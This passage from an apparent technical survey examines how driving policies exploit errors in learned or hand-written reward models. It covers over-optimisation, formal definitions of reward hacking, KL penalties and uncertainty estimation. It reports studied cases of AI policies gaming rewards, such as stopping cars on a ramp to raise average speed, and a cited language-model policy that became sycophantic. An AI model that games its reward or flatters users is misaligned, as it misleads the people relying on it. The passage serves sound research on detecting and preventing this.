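As an illustration, suppose that a planner generates 100 candidate trajectories and a reward model picks one. The candidates' true quality follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's error follows the same distribution, independently of quality, and the score is the sum of the two. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal averages about 2.5. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages about 3.5. In general, the expected quality behind a score *s* is

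$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. They are equal here, so only half of the winning score, about 1.8, is real.

This is disappointing but fairly harmless, because the winner is still much better than the average candidate, and generating more candidates improves it further. That depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Now suppose another reward model scores 99% of candidates exactly right and gives each of the rest an undeserved bonus between 0 and 100.

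| Candidates | True quality of winner, normal errors | True quality of winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With ten candidates, the reward model with rare errors makes the better choice. It would also do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. With 1,000 candidates, about ten get a mistaken bonus, and the one with the largest bonus nearly always wins, however badly it drives. Statisticians call such errors *heavy-tailed*. Scores between 0 and 1, like PDMS, limit the size of the error, but a missed collision can still turn a 0 into 0.9, while two decent plans may differ by only a few hundredths.

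Reinforcement learning, unlike choosing the highest-scoring trajectory in one scene, averages reward errors over thousands of updates. Random errors partly cancel, but if the reward model consistently overrates a behaviour, the policy learns that behaviour. Training also changes which trajectories the reward model has to score. A test set contains trajectories from human drivers and earlier planners, so good accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy on manoeuvres that only the new policy produces. In closed loop, those manoeuvres also take the car into situations missing from the test set.

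Exploitable errors have at least four causes, and each calls for a different repair.

### An attribute missing from the reward

PDMS has no term for following the route command and gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the second omission. They shifted route-following plans sideways into lanes running the other way, without changing the speeds. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted plans in which both passed the collision and drivable-area checks and made almost equal progress. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic direction, and their mean PDMS differed from that of the correct plans by about 0.00002.

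When a reward omits some aspect of driving, a policy can drive badly in that respect without penalty, but it doesn't always do so. Zhu and colleagues compared published driving policies before and after reinforcement learning on PDMS or a similar reward. Heading jitter, in radians, measures how much the planned direction wobbles.

| Policy | PDMS | Correct driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
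|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

ReCogDrive got worse on all three measures that PDMS leaves out, while NoRD improved on all three. NoRD may have had easier improvements to make, because it started from a much weaker imitation policy and even after training scores below ReCogDrive's starting point. The damage to ReCogDrive is also modest, since EPDMS, which includes both direction and lane keeping, still rose by almost two points for each version.

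These policies trained on written scores, but a reward model that copies PDMS inherits the same omissions.

### A cue that went with good driving

A reward model can also learn to predict correct labels for the wrong reason. Suppose raters compare plans on city streets, where the careful plan is nearly always the slower one. A reward model could predict most of their choices by scoring the slower plan higher, and it would do well on held-out comparisons from the same streets. But a policy trained on it might then join a motorway at 40 km/h, which is dangerously slow.

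In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien, He and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences in simulated robot tasks such as reaching for a target and feeding a person. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check both the reward model and the policy trained on it. Some reward models predicted held-out preferences accurately but produced policies that did the task badly. Irrelevant input features, noisy preferences and missing state information all made the problem worse.

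The experiment matters for driving because developers usually report a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels. If DriveCritic is accurate partly because it recognises the human driver's trajectory, a planner trained with it would learn to look like a recorded driver, which is not the same as driving well.

### Plans unlike the training data

The clearest evidence about a learned driving reward comes from a search method that involves no policy training. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents this method, TOAD, which starts from the plan chosen by an existing planner. TOAD samples 64 variations of the plan's acceleration and steering, scores them with a reward model, keeps the best eight, and samples again around those. After several rounds, it returns either the result or the original plan, whichever has the better predicted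 score after a deduction for discomfort.

The experiment used scorers from three planners. Those from GTRS-A and SparseDriveV2 were trained to score fixed lists of trajectories, while DrivoR's was trained alongside a generator that produces new trajectories for every scene. The table shows the true EPDMS on difficult NAVSIM scenes. "Re-rank" means the scorer only chose among the planner's existing candidates.

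| Planner | Original | GTRS-A, re-rank | GTRS-A, search | SparseDriveV2, re-rank | SparseDriveV2, search | DrivoR, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 34.7 | 34.5 | 23.9 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 49.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 40.9 | 40.3 | 38.1 | 9.5 | 29.6 | 49.7 |
| DrivoR | 54.6 | 38.2 | 24.7 | 39.0 | 40.1 | 56.3 |

Hydra-MDP and GTRS-A use the same list of trajectories. Re-ranking that list with GTRS-A's scorer lowers the true score slightly, and searching outside the list lowers it more. On DrivoR's freely generated plans, even re-ranking with the same scorer lowers the true score by 16 points, and searching lowers it by 30. The search over-optimises the learned reward by finding plans with higher predicted scores but lower true ones.

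The results for SparseDriveV2's scorer fit this pattern less well. The scorer does worse when used for re-ranking than for search, perhaps because the search stays close to a plan that the original planner had already rated highly. Some of the losses therefore come from the scorer being poor, rather than from optimising harder against it.

DrivoR's scorer improved every planner that Xu and colleagues tried, so a learned reward can remain useful under search. But on a separate set of validation scenes, the true score of one planner, iPad, peaked after five rounds of search and then fell. Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to an imperfect match between the scorer and EPDMS, and note that the scorer has no term for comfort across successive plans.

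### The easiest component

A reward with several terms can rise while one of its terms falls. Suppose a reward averages progress and courtesy towards other drivers. At a crowded merge, the policy can raise progress just by accelerating, but raising courtesy requires predicting what other drivers will do, which is harder to learn. If accelerating adds 0.3 to progress and takes 0.2 from courtesy, the average rises, so training reinforces accelerating.

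The fall in comfort when Chen and colleagues trained on PDMS may be a real example. Zhu and colleagues found a similar trade-off within EPDMS on NAVSIM's difficult scenes. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B kept to the drivable area in 90.7 per cent of the original scenes, up from 82.7, and its progress score rose from 82.8 to 85.6, but its score for comfort across successive plans fell from 76.4 to 32.9. The overall EPDMS, which also covers a second set of synthetic scenes, doesn't show this trade-off. It went from 27.8 to 27.0, a change too small to distinguish from noise.

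PDMS puts little pressure on a policy to keep the ride comfortable, because almost every plan passes the comfort check. In Zhu and colleagues' NAVSIM tests, only 0.14 per cent of cases failed it. NAVSIM also measures the motion of a simulated car, whose controller smooths the plan as it follows it. For ReCogDrive-2B, training raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, while the peak in the simulated car's forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing the plans of another planner, DiffusionDriveV2, removed over 70 per cent of their jitter but changed the mean PDMS by less than 0.01.

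A component score may rise even if the behavior it is named after does not improve. PDMS gives no progress credit to a plan that hits a vehicle or leaves the road. NoRD's progress score rose because the share of its plans that passed those checks increased by about 11 percentage points. Progress hardly changed among the plans that passed, and NoRD's plans became slower and shorter.

### More capable policies and longer training

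A flaw in a reward may be harmless until a policy is capable enough to exploit it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic response, blood-glucose management and an Atari game.

In the traffic task, a policy controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a motorway. The true objective is a short average journey time, but one of the flawed rewards uses high average speed instead, which usually goes with shorter journeys. Smaller policy networks learned to merge, but those above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp, which let the motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited.

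A policy rewarded for average speed can score higher by keeping cars on the ramp. In an invented example, if 100 cars all slow to 25 metres per second to let the ramp traffic in, the average speed is 25. If ten cars are stopped on the ramp and the other 90 travel at 30, the average is 27, even though the ten stopped cars never arrive. Pan and colleagues found that more capable policies often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, sometimes with a sudden change in behaviour. A reward that worked with a smaller network can therefore fail with a larger one, and results from the smaller network may not reveal the problem.

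Training for longer has a similar effect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, also from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it for language models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled comparisons, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller ones. The true score, meaning the score from the large model, first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the curve

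$$R_{\text{true}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave a higher peak. The experiment could measure how closely a small model copies a large one, but not whether either of them captures what people want.

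Later work has found the same problem in other forms. Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that direct preference optimisation shows a similar rise and fall, even though it trains no separate reward model. *AutoRule* (2025) tracked language models over two passes through the training data and reports that rewards based on explicit rules resisted hacking on both familiar and new kinds of prompt, while one baseline resisted it only on familiar ones. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model. A policy that had learned to game coding rewards also became more sycophantic, although it had not been rewarded for flattering users. It isn't clear what the equivalent of this would be in driving, where the outputs are much simpler than text.

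### Gains that reverse in closed loop

A car may not follow its planned trajectory exactly. Zhu and colleagues ran policies for four seconds in 288 failure-prone scenes, with a new plan every half second. In one version, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at the planned positions. The table gives PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

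| Policy | With a controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

For three of the four policies, training greatly improved driving with the controller but made it much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

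In an earlier playback run, 83 per cent of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning predicted that the car would slow down. But each new plan, made half a second later, set a speed about 2.2 metres per second higher than the previous plan had predicted for the same moment. Every revision was upwards in 196 scenes, compared with one scene before training. Qwen-Drive kept postponing the planned slowdown, and a reward that scores each four-second plan separately doesn't penalise this.

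Zhu and colleagues haven't isolated the cause of the reversal. Playback is also unrealistic, since a real car has a controller and can't jump to a requested position. The result means that the gain depends on both the policy and the controller, so a manufacturer who changes the controller would have to test again. It doesn't mean that these policies would drive off real roads.

However, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between PDMS and the closed-loop driving score was 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Several of the eight choose their plans with a network that imitates such scores, so optimising for the score had not made it useless. SafeDrive's rank changed the most, from third on PDMS to fifth in closed loop. Wang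 and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises more heavily.

Eight planners is a small sample, and a ranking of different planners can't show what happens to one planner as it is trained harder to raise the score. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts a commercial driver-assistance model to closed-loop driving, is less favourable to open-loop scores, finding that they reflect closed-loop ability only weakly.

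There is little evidence so far of a policy learning to game a reward model for driving. Most of the evidence concerns PDMS itself rather than a learned model of it, and TOAD's failures come from a search rather than a trained policy. The policies trained on DriveReward's predictions did not game the reward model, judging by true PDMS. But their comfort fell, and this and Zhu and colleagues' results suggest checking more than the score that the reward model imitates.

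### Two formal definitions

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, published in 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether raising the proxy can ever lower the true reward. Let *J*(π, *R*) be the expected return of policy π under reward *R*. A proxy is *hackable* within a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J(\pi', R_{\text{proxy}}) > J(\pi, R_{\text{proxy}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi', R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi, R_{\text{true}})$$

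Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition, even one that rewards the same things as the true reward. Suppose the true reward is progress plus twice the clearance from other road users, and the proxy is progress plus clearance. A policy that gains 1.5 units of progress and loses one of clearance raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the set contains all stochastic policies, it always includes two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, unless the two rewards rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. With a limited set of policies, a useful proxy can be unhackable, because no available policy makes the harmful trade.

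This explains why a perfect proxy is too much to ask for, but it doesn't separate good proxies from bad ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan addressed that in *Correlated Proxies*, published in 2025. They start from a reference policy, such as one trained by imitation, and measure how well the two rewards agree on the situations and actions that it encounters. As Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, restate the definition, a proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

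$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{R_{\text{proxy}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{proxy}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} \cdot \frac{R_{\text{true}} - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\right] = r, \qquad r > 0$$

Here μ_ref is how often the reference policy visits each state-action pair, and *J* is scaled to equal the average reward under those frequencies. The formula is an ordinary correlation coefficient. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

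The definition fits driving well, because developers normally begin with an imitation policy and want to know whether reinforcement learning has made it worse. It also allows the two rewards to disagree completely in situations that the imitation policy never reaches, so a high correlation in ordinary traffic doesn't rule out disastrous driving on a verge. The definition is stricter than everyday use of the term, because a policy must do worse overall on the true objective to count as hacking. ReCogDrive's lane keeping got worse, but if EPDMS were the true objective, its overall gain on the ordinary test scenes would mean that no hacking had occurred.

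Correlation does give some protection if the policy stays close to the reference. Let *p* be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations. Liu and colleagues prove that the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

$$r\,p - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

where χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is zero if they are identical. It is 1 if the new policy spends all its time on what used to be half of the driving, in the same proportions as before, and it is infinite if the policy does anything that the reference never did.

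With *r* at 0.8, *p* at 0.5 and χ² at 0.5, the bound is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1, so the true reward must have improved. If the policy had to change more to get the same proxy gain, with χ² at 1.25, the bound is −0.2 and the true reward may have fallen. Nobody can calculate *r* for driving, because nobody can write down the true objective. The bound is therefore more useful as a reason to keep the policy close to the reference than as a guarantee of safety.

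### The penalty for leaving the imitation policy

The standard guard against gaming follows the same reasoning. Developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

so that it gives up some reward for every departure from the imitation policy. The solution is the formula behind direct preference optimisation: each trajectory's probability under the imitation policy, multiplied by *e* to the power *R*/β and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

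Suppose a load falls off a lorry ahead. The imitation policy nearly always brakes in its lane. A reward model gives that plan a score of 0. It gives 1 to braking while moving towards the edge of the lane, and 3 to putting two wheels on the verge.

| Plan | Score | Imitation policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 89.9% | 75.5% | 44.0% | 0.5% |
| Brake and move over | 1 | 10.0% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 3.2% |
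| Use the verge | 3 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 19.8% | 96.2% |

The strong penalty prevents an accident if the reward model has overlooked a ditch, but it also prevents the best response if the verge is clear and is the only way to avoid the load. The formula treats the two cases identically because it contains only the plan's score and how often the imitation policy would choose that plan. Recordings contain few emergencies, so the right manoeuvre in an emergency is likely to be one that the imitation policy rarely chooses.

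TOAD provides some evidence that staying close to the original plan helps. It penalizes departures from that plan's acceleration and steering. When Xu and colleagues removed this penalty, the true score fell by 4.5 points for DrivoR and 4.1 for iPad. With the weaker scorers, they added a rule that stops the search when the scorer's confidence drops, and they required the original planner's scorer to prefer the new plan as well. These safeguards brought DrivoR back to between 54.2 and 54.8, compared with 54.6 without search, so the search no longer did harm but had almost no benefit.

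In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score at a given distance from its starting point but did not improve its true score. It worked much like stopping training early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that the penalty can fail altogether when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed and have no upper limit. A policy can then get an enormous proxy reward by giving slightly more probability to a few greatly overrated trajectories, with almost no increase in KL divergence and no real improvement. A score capped at 1 rules out that extreme case.

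KL also usually compares actions one state at a time, which can hide large differences in where the car ends up. Steering one degree further left at every step is a small change to each action, but it soon takes the car off the road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in how often the policy visits each state, using the χ² divergence. Liu and colleagues instead train against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and report better worst-case results in five test environments.

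Yang and colleagues' CRAFT loosens the restriction by penalising distance from a slowly updated copy of the policy instead of a fixed reference. The policy can then change a lot through small steps, but those steps can also gradually teach it to exploit an error. NoRD makes the restriction absolute by choosing only from a fixed list of trajectories derived from human driving. That may have helped it avoid ReCogDrive's side effects, but it can't perform a manoeuvre that isn't on the list.

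A better guard would restrict the policy only where the reward model is likely to be wrong. For the verge, that would require an estimate of how reliable the score of 3 is.

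## Measuring how far a learned reward can be trusted

A reward model normally returns one number for each plan. A score of 3 for putting two wheels on the verge looks the same whether the training data contained hundreds of verges or none. To tell these cases apart, developers need a second number that estimates how much the score might change with more training data. They usually get it by training several models, adding random noise to one model, or keeping a range of plausible reward weights instead of a single set.

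### Several models instead of one

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. They all learn to fit the labels, so they have to give similar scores to plans like those in the training data. For other plans the labels impose no such agreement, and the scores depend partly on where each network started. With *K* models, the reward is the mean score and the uncertainty is the standard deviation:

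$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the car's lane. One plan is to change lanes, which happens thousands of times in the training data. The other is to drive round the tree on the verge, which never happens in the data. Five models each score both plans between 0 and 1.

| Plan | Five scores | Mean | Spread *u* |
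|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes | 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.016 |
| Use the verge | 0.95, 0.40, 0.85, 0.15, 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

A developer with only the first model would see scores of 0.95 for the verge and 0.88 for the lane change, and would choose the verge. The ensemble ranks the lane change higher, and the large spread in its scores for the verge shows that its overall score for that option is little better than a guess.

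*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, turns the spread into a range by adding and subtracting a multiple of *u*. With a multiple of 2, the lane change's range runs from 0.87 to 0.93, and the verge's runs from −0.05 to 1.29, which covers every possible score. A ranking of two options counts as confident only if their ranges don't overlap, so this one doesn't count because the verge's range contains the lane change's.

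### Dropout at prediction time

*Dropout* switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, the same plan gets a slightly different score each time, and 20 passes through one network give 20 scores to use in the ensemble formulas. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. *Reinforced Imitative Trajectory Planning for Urban Automated Driving* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a reward learned from recorded driving.

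A simple network shows where the spread comes from. Suppose that its last layer adds up the contributions *c*ⱼ of 100 units, that dropout removes each unit with probability *p*, and that the network scales up the remaining units to compensate. The variance of the score is then

$$u^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

In a familiar scene, each unit might contribute 0.01, for a total of 1. With *p* at 0.1, the spread is 0.03. In an unfamiliar scene, half of the units might contribute 0.30 and the other half −0.28, so the total is still 1, but the spread is 0.97. In scenes from the data, training discourages large contributions that cancel, because dropout would make the scores erratic, but it doesn't discourage them in other scenes.

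The spread also depends on *p*, which the designer chooses. If the contributions stay the same, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 makes every spread 1.5 times as large, although the network's predictions are no less accurate. Developers therefore have to compare the spread with actual errors before they can interpret it.

### A posterior over reward weights

Bayesian IRL starts from a *prior*, a distribution over the reward weights *w* that the designer considers plausible, and updates it with the data *D*:

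$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

For recorded driving, *P*(*D* | *w*) can come from the maximum-entropy formula, and for comparisons it comes from Bradley-Terry. The result is the *posterior*. If the reward is a weighted sum of features *f*, and the posterior has mean *w̄* and covariance Σ, the score and its uncertainty are

$$\bar r = \bar w^{\top} f, \qquad u = \sqrt{f^{\top}\Sigma f}$$

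The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute. A common shortcut, the *Laplace approximation*, finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them. For comparisons between pairs of plans, this gives

$$\Sigma^{-1} = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\,\Delta f_i\,\Delta f_i^{\top}$$

where Δ*f*ᵢ is the difference in features between the two plans, *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero.

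Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons the two plans differ only by one unit of closeness to a parked car, and the model gives each plan a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Each comparison adds 0.25 to the total for closeness. With λ at 0.1, that total comes to 25.1, so the weight on closeness has a standard deviation of √(1/25.1), or 0.2. If no plan in the data uses the verge, the weight on "wheels on the verge" keeps the prior's standard deviation of √(1/0.1), or 3.2. Any plan that uses the verge then has an uncertainty of at least 3.2.

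Unlike an ensemble, this method shows the developer which weight is uncertain. For example, recorded driving barely constrains the size of the collision penalty, so the posterior would have nearly the same shape as the prior above a penalty of about 10. But the posterior only includes weights for features on the designer's list. If no feature covers the route command, the posterior can't represent uncertainty about the weight for missing an exit. Inverse reward design applies similar reasoning to a hand-written reward, which it treats as evidence of what the designer wanted.

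### Splitting the variance

Disagreement between models measures epistemic uncertainty, but a prediction can also be uncertain because people disagree. Let *Y* be 1 if the next rater prefers plan A and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for a model's weights. The total variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

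The epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions. The aleatoric part is the average variance that each model expects in the raters' answers, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a predicted probability *p*. The two cases below have the same average prediction and total variance. (The variances divide by five, not four, so that the parts add up exactly.)

| Case | Probability that the rater prefers A | Total | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
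|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene, evenly matched plans | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar scene | 0.95, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.145 | 0.105 |

Collecting more labels would reduce only the epistemic part.

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what the designer assumes about the noise. *RewardUQ* assumes that each plan has one fixed reward and only the rater's choice is random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, treat the reward as variable too, because people differ and the same person's preferences can change with mood. Each of their networks outputs a mean and a standard deviation for several qualities of a language model's answer. The predicted variances give the aleatoric part, and the gap between networks gives the epistemic part.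 Zeng and colleagues set the aleatoric part to the same constant for every driving scene, so it can't identify scenes where human judgement varies more.

### Centring rewards learned from preferences

The five models' scores for the verge shared a scale because the models were trained to copy scores between 0 and 1. Rewards learned from comparisons have no such scale, because adding 100 to every reward in a scene leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each model in an ensemble can therefore settle on a different constant for each scene, which makes the median or minimum of their scores meaningless. The spread of the scores is meaningless for the same reason.

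Suppose one model gives plans A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 102 and 101. Both predict that 73 per cent of raters prefer A, so they agree completely, but the spread for A is 71. Conversely, if one model gives A and B rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 2, the spread for A is zero although the models rank the plans in opposite orders.

Centring fixes both cases. If the developer subtracts each model's average for the two plans, the agreeing models both give 0.5 and −0.5. The disagreeing models give A 0.5 and −0.5, so their disagreement now appears in the spread. Eisenstein and colleagues do this during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair,

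$$\eta\,\big(r(\text{preferred}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)^2$$

which pushes each pair's average towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and notes that developers often overlook this step. Another option is to measure the spread of the *difference* between two plans, where the constant cancels. Neither method makes rewards comparable between scenes.

### Does the spread match the errors?

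A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. When it gives plans an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, about 80 per cent of them should avoid one. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, sorts *n* predictions into bins *B*ₘ by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction with what happened:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average prediction in } B_m\,\big|$$

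*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains that this error can be zero for a useless model. If 80 per cent of all plans avoid a collision, a model that returns 0.8 for every plan is perfectly calibrated but can't help a planner choose between them. The *Brier score*, which averages the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, would be 0.16 for this model and 0 for one that was always certain and right.

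*RewardUQ* compared four methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model, an ensemble of eight lightly modified copies of the whole model, dropout with 20 passes, and a Bayesian last layer. It trained them on three sets of human or AI preferences and tested them on a standard benchmark for reward models. The main score rose with confident correct choices and fell with confident mistakes.

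The Bayesian last layer performed best in most settings but lost to the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training sets. The starting model and its size mattered more than the uncertainty method. The two methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, and worse than the others when it was a general language model. Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, with errors typically below 0.1, but the ensemble of small networks became unstable at the largest model size, 32 billion parameters.

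All of this evidence comes from text. The study didn't train any policies on these rewards, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty remains accurate once a policy is trained to maximize them. The finding about starting models may carry over to driving, since a small reward head on a general vision model also depends on what that model extracts from the image. But nobody appears to have published a study of whether a driving reward model's uncertainty matches its errors.

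*D-JEPA* (2026) comes closest. It trains a small network to correct the predicted scores of a planner's 32 candidate trajectories towards the official ones, then uses separate recordings to decide how much of the correction to apply, if any. This calibrates the score but not its margin of error, which a developer also needs when deciding whether to trust a plan. Testing that margin would be fairly easy on NAVSIM, because its rules can compute the true PDMS for any plan, so each predicted spread can be compared with the actual error.

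### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose that most drivers in the training data follow lorries too closely on the motorway, and that no lorry in the data ever brakes hard. In a new plan, the car follows a lorry at 30 metres per second with a gap of 15 metres, or half a second. The five models score the plan 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.93 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.93 and a spread of 0.011.

If the lorry brakes hard and the car starts braking equally hard 0.8 seconds later, the car needs a gap of 24 metres. If a fair score for tailgating were 0.3, the ensemble would be wrong by 0.63, more than 50 times its spread. The ensemble also scores tailgating higher than the ordinary lane change, with a smaller spread, so a planner that considered both the mean and the spread would still choose to tailgate. Labels from PDMS might not help, because if the lorry holds its speed in the recording, a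 plan that follows at the same speed avoids a collision and passes the time-to-collision check.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why the spread misses this. Write each model's error as *c* + *u*ⱼ, where *c* is the part that all *J* models share and *u*ⱼ is model *j*'s own part, independent of the others. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

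Averaging the models' scores reduces their individual errors, and the models' disagreement measures those errors, but the error they share remains in the mean in full and doesn't affect their disagreement. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. The five models would give the same scores whether tailgating deserved 0.93 and they were right, or it deserved 0.3 and they all overrated it by about the same amount. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a simulation in which the lorry brakes.

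Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, an ensemble of *J* models is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, five models are worth 1.7, and no number of models is worth more than two. This matters most when a planner searches for high scores. For normally distributed errors with mean zero and variance *v* in the ensemble's mean, the average overrating of the best-scoring of *K* candidates is at most √(2*v* ln *K*). With 64 candidates and a standard error of 0.2 for each model, the bound is 0.58 for one model, 0.45 for five with ρ at 0.5, and 0.41 for an unlimited number.

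Experiments with language models show the same pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and their accuracies on ordinary test data were almost identical. The models disagreed more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them. Ensembles worked better than single models, but policies still exploited the errors that all members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics with several evaluators instead of one. This made the reward smoother, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

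The closest driving example measures trust in predicted observations rather than rewards. In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) trained five small networks to predict a simulated car's next observation, and used their disagreement to decide how closely the car's policy should follow a teacher that could see everything. In the hardest setting, each nearby vehicle had a 50 per cent chance of disappearing from the car's view at every step. A missing vehicle appeared as zeros in both the networks' inputs and their targets, so the networks could agree without knowing where it was. The teacher's influence fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of 50,000 training steps. Reducing that influence on a fixed schedule worked better than basing it on the networks' disagreement. Haklidir suggests training the networks to predict the full state, including hidden vehicles, but has not tested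 this.

Five copies of DriveReward could likewise agree on a wrong score for a lane change, because none of them would see a car alongside.

### Making the models differ, and what it costs

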